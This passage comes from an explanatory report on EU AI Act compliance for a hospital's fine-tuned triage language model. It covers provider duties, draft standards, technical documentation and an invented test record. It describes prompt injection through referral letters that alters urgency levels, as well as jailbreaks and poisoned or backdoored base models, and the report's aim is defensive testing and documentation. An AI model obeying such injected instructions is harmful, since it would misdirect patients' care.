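| Turns a general chat assistant into a triage system | Provider, because the new purpose is high-risk |

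In the last two cases, the original supplier stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the information and technical access needed for compliance, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignored such a statement would take on the provider's duties without a right to the supplier's help, so it should read the terms before fine-tuning.

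### When retraining requires a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system is high-risk because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, the provider does this without an outside inspector. Medical device rules may require further checks.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after every substantial modification. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or change the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

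Suppose the hospital retrains its model with another year of records. The purpose is the same, so whether the hospital needs a new assessment depends on whether it planned the change and whether the change affects compliance. It can't judge the effect on compliance from the data, because the same data can affect two models very differently, so it has to repeat its attack tests.

The hospital could reduce the uncertainty by including a plan for yearly retraining in its first assessment. The plan would specify the source of the records, the training settings, the tests and the limits that each new version has to meet. If a retrained model stayed within those limits, the hospital would have a good argument that the retraining wasn't a substantial modification. A plan that only mentioned "regular updates" would be much weaker, because almost any change would fit it.

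Other changes are easier to classify. If the hospital assessed the system only for adults and later used it for children, it would have changed the system's purpose. If it gave the model an e-mail-sending tool that the assessment hadn't foreseen, an injection could cause harm in a new way, which could easily affect compliance.

### The one-third guideline

A separate rule decides when someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold based on computing power:

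computing power used for the modification > one third of the computing power used to train the original model

An estimate shows how far the hospital is from this limit. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose the base model has 8 billion parameters and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The hospital fine-tunes it on 100,000 visits of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens.

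original training ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

fine-tuning ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

One third of the first figure is 2.4 × 10²³, 100,000 times what the hospital used. Even ten passes through the records would leave the hospital far below the threshold.

The hospital therefore doesn't take on the duties of a general-purpose model's provider, but it is still the provider of a high-risk system, because that role doesn't depend on computing power. Even a fine-tune that falls below the one-third threshold can therefore create a duty to test.

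### When the rules apply

The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

Emergency triage is in Annex III, so the hospital should plan for December 2027. Triage software can also be a medical device, which may bring it under Annex I, but relying on Annex I's later date would be risky.

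The delay also gives the standards bodies more time. The Commission had asked them to finish the standards for the Act by 30 April 2025, and most were still unfinished when the amendment took effect.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

Providers don't have to follow European standards, but they have a strong incentive to. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes harmonised, and a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The relevant document for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, which is still a draft, so following it creates no such presumption.

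The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in iTeh Standards' catalogue. DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted comments until 15 July. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but the committee first has to deal with the comments, and it has missed earlier dates. The Commission would then have to cite the finished standard.

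Four principles in the introduction explain how to apply the draft:

1. It is for high-risk systems, but developers of other systems can use it too.
2. It covers security risks specific to AI and doesn't replace ordinary IT security, data governance or human oversight.
3. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.
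4. No measure removes every risk, so the aim is proportionate protection based on evidence and the state of the art.

The third principle could matter a lot for backdoors, since no existing scanner finds them all. The hospital might scan the model, explain what the scanner can miss, and add the fixed rule on vital signs as an alternative measure. The principle could also become an excuse for skipping difficult tests if assessors demand little justification.

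Only the headings of the working clauses are free to read. Clauses 5 to 9 cover, in order, a general security framework and the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. Clause 9 includes a part on accepting risk. Clause 10 covers measures against each kind of attack, divided into the same five tasks as Article 15: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.

Judging by the page numbers, the draft seems to give language models little space. The part on threats to generative AI starts on page 35, and the next clause starts on page 36. The measures against data poisoning run from page 24 to page 26. The draft may cover prompt injection elsewhere, but it is unlikely to give developers of language-model systems a detailed testing manual.

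Clause 11 is about testing. Its headings don't reveal the requirements, but they give the hospital a reasonable idea of which evidence to prepare.

| Heading in clause 11 | Evidence the hospital could prepare |
|---|---|
| Life cycle triggers | A list of events that require new tests, such as retraining or adding a tool |
| Poisoning resistance testing | Results from trial models trained on deliberately contaminated data |
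| Adversarial testing | Results for each kind of jailbreak and injection |
| Attacker knowledge assumptions (part of adversarial testing) | A description of what the simulated attacker knew about the system |
| Composite and red-team testing | Results from people who attacked the complete system by several routes |
| Acceptance criteria | The limits set before testing, with reasons |

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the part on acceptance criteria starts on the same page as the next clause's introduction, so it can't be long. It seems more likely to cover how providers should set and justify their own limits than to list a maximum success rate for every attack. The hospital would be unwise to delay its own decision in the hope of finding a number there.

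### The other standards

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a separate draft standard numbered prEN 18228, covers the risk management that Article 9 requires. The European standards bodies sent it out for comment in May 2026. The hospital would need it alongside the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, because that standard helps providers identify AI-specific threats but doesn't set up a complete risk management system.

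Work on accuracy is at an earlier stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project for prEN 18229-4, the draft standard on accuracy. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will contain requirements and guidance for organisations in every sector. The committee had earlier planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in part 2 of the series, so the new project suggests it has separated them. Neither subject had a harmonised standard when the Commission cited its first standard for the Act in October.

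That first standard was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* page dates its legal effect from 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, about three months after the standard came out in July. If prEN 18282 came out in January 2027 and the Commission cited it as quickly, providers would have a harmonised cybersecurity standard about eight months before the December deadline.

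Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for developing, checking and maintaining their products. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the EN 18286 standard to this article. The hospital could use the standard to decide who approves a retrained model and who investigates a failed test. Following the standard creates no presumption that the model resists attacks, because a hospital with excellent procedures can still install a model that is easy to hijack.

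### Who writes the standards

Harmonised standards have legal consequences, but private organisations write them. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission wasn't doing enough to make this process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, describes the complainant's main concerns, which were the lack of public access to the agendas and minutes of the committee responsible for the AI standards and the lack of transparency about its members.

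The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it properly reviews standards before approving them. But she asked it to use the means it has to encourage those bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions.

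The request matters for attack testing because the Act leaves so much to the standards. If prEN 18282 ends up with weak acceptance criteria, patients' groups and security researchers will want to know who argued for them and why. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Ombudsman noted in her letter that the court didn't decide whether the same applies to the agendas, minutes and participant lists behind them.

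## How test results are documented

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to record its tests in the technical documentation. The provider must have this file ready before the system goes on the market or into service, and must keep it up to date. Customers get a much shorter document, the instructions for use.

### What the technical file contains

The file has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough clear information to check that it does. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page lets smaller companies, including start-ups, use a simplified form. If the triage software is also a medical device, one file has to cover both the Act and the medical device rules.

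The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. These points matter most for attack testing.

| Point | What the provider has to describe | In the triage file |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Pre-trained systems or tools from others, and how the provider changed them | The base model's version and the fine-tuning settings |
| 2(d) | Where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it | The provenance check on the archive |
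| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | The plan for yearly retraining |
| 2(g) | Test procedures, test data and metrics, with logs and reports | The jailbreak, injection and poisoning tests |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Filters and limits on who can edit the archive |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why altered urgency levels matter more than rude replies |
| 6 | Changes made during the system's life | Each retraining, with its test results |

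Point 2(g) of Annex IV to the EU AI Act covers metrics for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant requirements", which include cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention attacks. It also requires the people responsible to date and sign every test report.

Annex IV doesn't specify how detailed the logs must be. Nobody could check the judge's decisions or make the paired comparison described earlier from totals alone, so the hospital should save every prompt, answer and verdict. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives more detail on what to include and how long to keep it.

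### What the draft standard adds

Clause 12 of prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard, covers documentation. According to the contents list from iTeh Standards, the clause begins with general requirements, followed by parts on relevant circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, cybersecurity risks, technical measures and testing, and instructions for use.

The hospital could usefully organize its file under these headings. Under "circumstances", it could explain that the system reads letters from outside. The vulnerability is that the model may obey instructions in those letters, and the threat is someone who wants a patient seen sooner. The hospital would then estimate the risk, describe its filter and report how often hidden instructions still worked. A reader could see how each threat was tested and which threats weren't tested.

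The draft's principle on alternative measures, described earlier, also requires the file to justify any substitute for a technique that isn't reasonably attainable. A useful justification would explain why the technique was unavailable, what the provider did instead and how well that worked. China's TC260-003 is stricter because the provider must prove that its alternative has the same safety effect.

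### Who reads the file, and for how long

The hospital carries out its own conformity assessment, so perhaps nobody outside it will read the file before the system goes into use. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on products, can inspect it later. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data that the authorities need for their work. The authorities can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

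These readers must keep what they learn confidential. Under *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must protect it and delete it when they no longer need it. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), trade secrecy claims will probably still make enforcement harder.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires the provider to keep the file available for 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service. If the triage system went into service on 2 December 2027, the hospital would need to keep the file until December 2037. Article 18 covers documents but doesn't mention the model's weights. The hospital should keep those too, because nobody could repeat an old test without them and an adapter takes up little space.

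### What the customer learns

If the hospital supplies its system to a smaller clinic, the clinic is a deployer and must receive instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the clinic can expect. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels, and foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

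The hospital might write that hidden instructions in letters changed the urgency level in 2.3% of test attempts, and that letters in other languages were not tested. A clinic with many foreign patients would then know it needed more evidence. But Article 13 doesn't entitle the clinic to the test logs or the attack texts, so it can't check the 2.3% figure from the instructions alone.

### A worked test record

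The Act prescribes no layout for a test report. The invented record below covers one attack on the triage system.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 1.4, tested complete with filters; hashes of the base model and adapter, system prompt and settings attached |
| Training data | Archive of 20 May 2027, 100,000 visits, hash attached |
| Attack | Instructions hidden in referral letters, to get a 1 for patients who should get a 4 |
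| Source | Six strategies, four from a public test set and two from the hospital's own testers |
| Attempts | 300 letters about invented patients, 50 per strategy, one attempt each |
| Judge | Program that reads the urgency field; two nurses agreed with it on all 100 runs they checked |
| Criterion | Upper end of the 95% interval below 5%, approved 1 June 2027 |
| Result | 7 of 300 succeeded (2.3%; interval 1.1% to 4.7%), tested 14 June 2027 |
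| Task success | 270 of 300 clean letters (90%), 264 of 300 altered letters (88%) |
| Verdict | Pass, signed 18 June 2027 by the head of security |
| Earlier runs | Version 1.3, without the letter filter, failed on 7 June with 12 of 300 |
| Remaining weaknesses | One strategy worked in 5 of its 50 letters; no adaptive attacks; all letters in one language |
| Retest | After any retraining, any change of base model, prompt, filter or tool, or a successful attack in use |

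**System and training data.** The hashes let an inspector check whether the hospital tested the same model it now uses. The settings would let someone repeat the test, which is why Seth and colleagues built SafeTune to log its settings, fix its random seeds and use specified versions of other software. If someone later finds poisoned records in the archive of 20 May, the data entry shows which models need attention.

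The source of the attacks shows how much of the test the model's maker could have seen in advance. The number of attack strategies helps a reader tell 300 varied attacks from 300 rewordings of one. The confidence interval may be too narrow, because attacks that share a strategy may not be independent.

A program that judges runs by their urgency field can read the field reliably, but it could miss a run in which the model left the field blank and put the level in its written reason. The nurses checked only a third of the 300 runs, and the system passed narrowly. An eighth successful attack would have raised the upper end of the interval to 5.2%, and the system would have failed, so it would be worth having people check all the runs.

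**Criterion, result and earlier runs.** The dates show that the hospital set its limit before either version's test and didn't relax it when version 1.3 failed. The earlier failure also makes the pass less convincing, because version 1.4 would have had about a one in 12 chance of passing even if the filter did nothing and the true rate remained 4%. An inspector who saw only version 1.4's result wouldn't know to ask for a larger test.

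**Task success.** The small difference between clean and altered letters shows that the system didn't resist the attacks simply by failing at triage.

**Remaining weaknesses.** One attack strategy worked 10% of the time, so an attacker who knew to use it would do much better than the 2.3% average. The system passed overall, but it would have failed the 5% criterion if tested against that strategy alone. The hospital should investigate this weakness.

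A reader can compare the retest entry with the list of later changes that Annex IV requires. If the hospital has since given the model an e-mail tool, the record is out of date.

The hospital would need similar records for jailbreaks, poisoning and attacks that lower a patient's urgency.

### What the maker of the base model has to share

Some information for the file has to come from the base model's maker, because the hospital can test attacks on a downloaded model but can't inspect the pre-training data for poison. How much help the hospital can expect from the maker depends on how it obtained the model.

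Under Article 25(2), the original provider must cooperate if the hospital turns a finished AI system into a high-risk one and the provider hasn't ruled out that change. The July 2026 amendment, shown on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, specifies that, where relevant, the provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

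If the hospital builds on a supplied model instead, Article 25(4) requires the hospital and the supplier to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the hospital needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't list what to include.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that suppliers might share information for Article 15 such as test procedures and their scope, events that could worsen performance, possible vulnerabilities, existing safeguards, and security updates. Schnurr also argues that a supplier should be able to refuse requests that aren't necessary for a specific legal duty. On that view, the hospital couldn't demand every test the maker had run. But it would have a good case for asking how the maker checked its training data for poisoning, because Article 15 names that attack and the hospital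 can't check the data itself.

An agreement also has to cover later discoveries. The hospital can ask questions when it investigates an incident, but it can't ask about a vulnerability it has never heard of. Schnurr therefore recommends that suppliers also send some information without being asked.

### The gap for downloaded models

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose AI models. Read literally, it requires the maker of an open model to have a written agreement with every provider that builds the model into a high-risk system. But the maker usually doesn't know who has downloaded the model, and a provider such as a hospital may have accepted only a standard licence.

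Schnurr proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This would address a real practical problem by sparing suppliers from obligations to companies they've never dealt with, but it would also leave the hospital with little more than the model's public documentation. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and the proposal would reduce suppliers' duties.

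A separate rule, Article 53, requires makers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build on those models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the maker has to record test results separately, in documentation that it gives to authorities on request. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) adds that the duty to inform other companies doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence. A hospital that downloads such a model may therefore have no right to information under Article 53 and no practical way to get an agreement under Article 25.

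Since July 2026, companies that build on general-purpose models have been able to report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The channel covers Articles 53 to 55, so it wouldn't help with a missing Article 25 agreement. In June, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

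Article 25 doesn't require the hospital to report its findings to the maker. But if the hospital found a backdoor in the base model, other users would probably have the same one, so an agreement could name a contact for such reports.

### Model cards and system cards

Most fine-tuned models have no technical file under the AI Act, and their public documentation is usually a model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents about a model's intended uses and test results. Developers who share models on the website Hugging Face can publish a card with each one.

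In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least consistently. The study counted evaluations of any kind, so cards that report attack tests are probably much rarer than its evaluation figure. It also wasn't limited to fine-tuned models, and habits may have changed since. Still, a fine-tuned model's card on the site probably won't show how fine-tuning affected the model's refusals.

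SafeTune attaches the measured fall in the refusal rate to each fine-tuned model it produces for an experiment. A model card could include this figure in one line, preferably with the over-refusal rate beside it. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher refusal rate alone as certification.

Large laboratories' system cards contain far more about attacks, such as the injection scores described earlier. But the cards rarely include a pass mark, and outsiders can't rerun the tests that use GPT-Red.

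### How much to disclose

A detailed test record can help an attacker. If the hospital published the attack texts and named the strategy that worked in 10% of letters, somebody could copy that strategy. Schnurr makes the same point about information on vulnerabilities and suggests publishing general information, sharing more sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement, and giving the most sensitive details only to an authority or a trusted third party.

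For the triage record, the hospital could publish the type of attack, the number of attempts, the overall result and the criterion used to judge it. Another hospital could use these details to compare systems, but an attacker would learn little from them about what to write. A clinic that uses the system could also learn in general terms which weaknesses remain. The attack texts and full logs would stay in the technical file.

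If the attacks are kept secret, other researchers can't check the test, and a provider can use security as an excuse to hide a poor result. A provider therefore has little reason to withhold the overall success rate, which would embarrass it more than it would help an attacker. Nurses don't need to know the wording of a successful injection, but they should know that a letter can change the urgency level and that they should check a surprising 1 or 4 against the patient.

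The third level has a legal problem when the information comes from a supplier. Article 25(4) requires the supplier to help the hospital, and Schnurr notes that it gives no separate legal basis for sending the information to an authority instead. If only the authority saw the information, the hospital might have to rely on a component without knowing its known weaknesses. A trusted tester could reduce this problem by examining the details and telling the hospital whether its planned safeguards were adequate.

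### A complete file on a weak test

A provider can meet every formal requirement and still run a poor test. Suppose the hospital tests its system with 30 old attacks from a public list, and all of them fail. It describes the procedure, saves the logs, and dates and signs the report. Even so, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as 9.5%, and the test shows almost nothing about newer attacks.

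A compliance checklist for Article 15 on the website of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, has a yes-or-no item for whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests, but treats whether the tests were thorough and covered all relevant scenarios as a matter of judgement. An inspector who checked only the yes-or-no items would approve a recorded test consisting of 30 old attacks.

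Good documentation makes a weak test easier to recognise. Someone who knows the field would see the small number of attempts, the age of the attacks and the lack of adaptive testing. Annex IV also requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system, which is hard to do convincingly for a test that leaves out the most likely attack. But this only helps if a competent person reads the file, and the hospital's self-assessment doesn't guarantee an outside reader.

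The hospital could ask an independent tester to review the plan before testing starts, when it is still easy to add attacks. After testing, the tester could rerun a random sample of the recorded attempts to check whether the record is accurate, and try a few new attacks to look for weaknesses that the original test missed.
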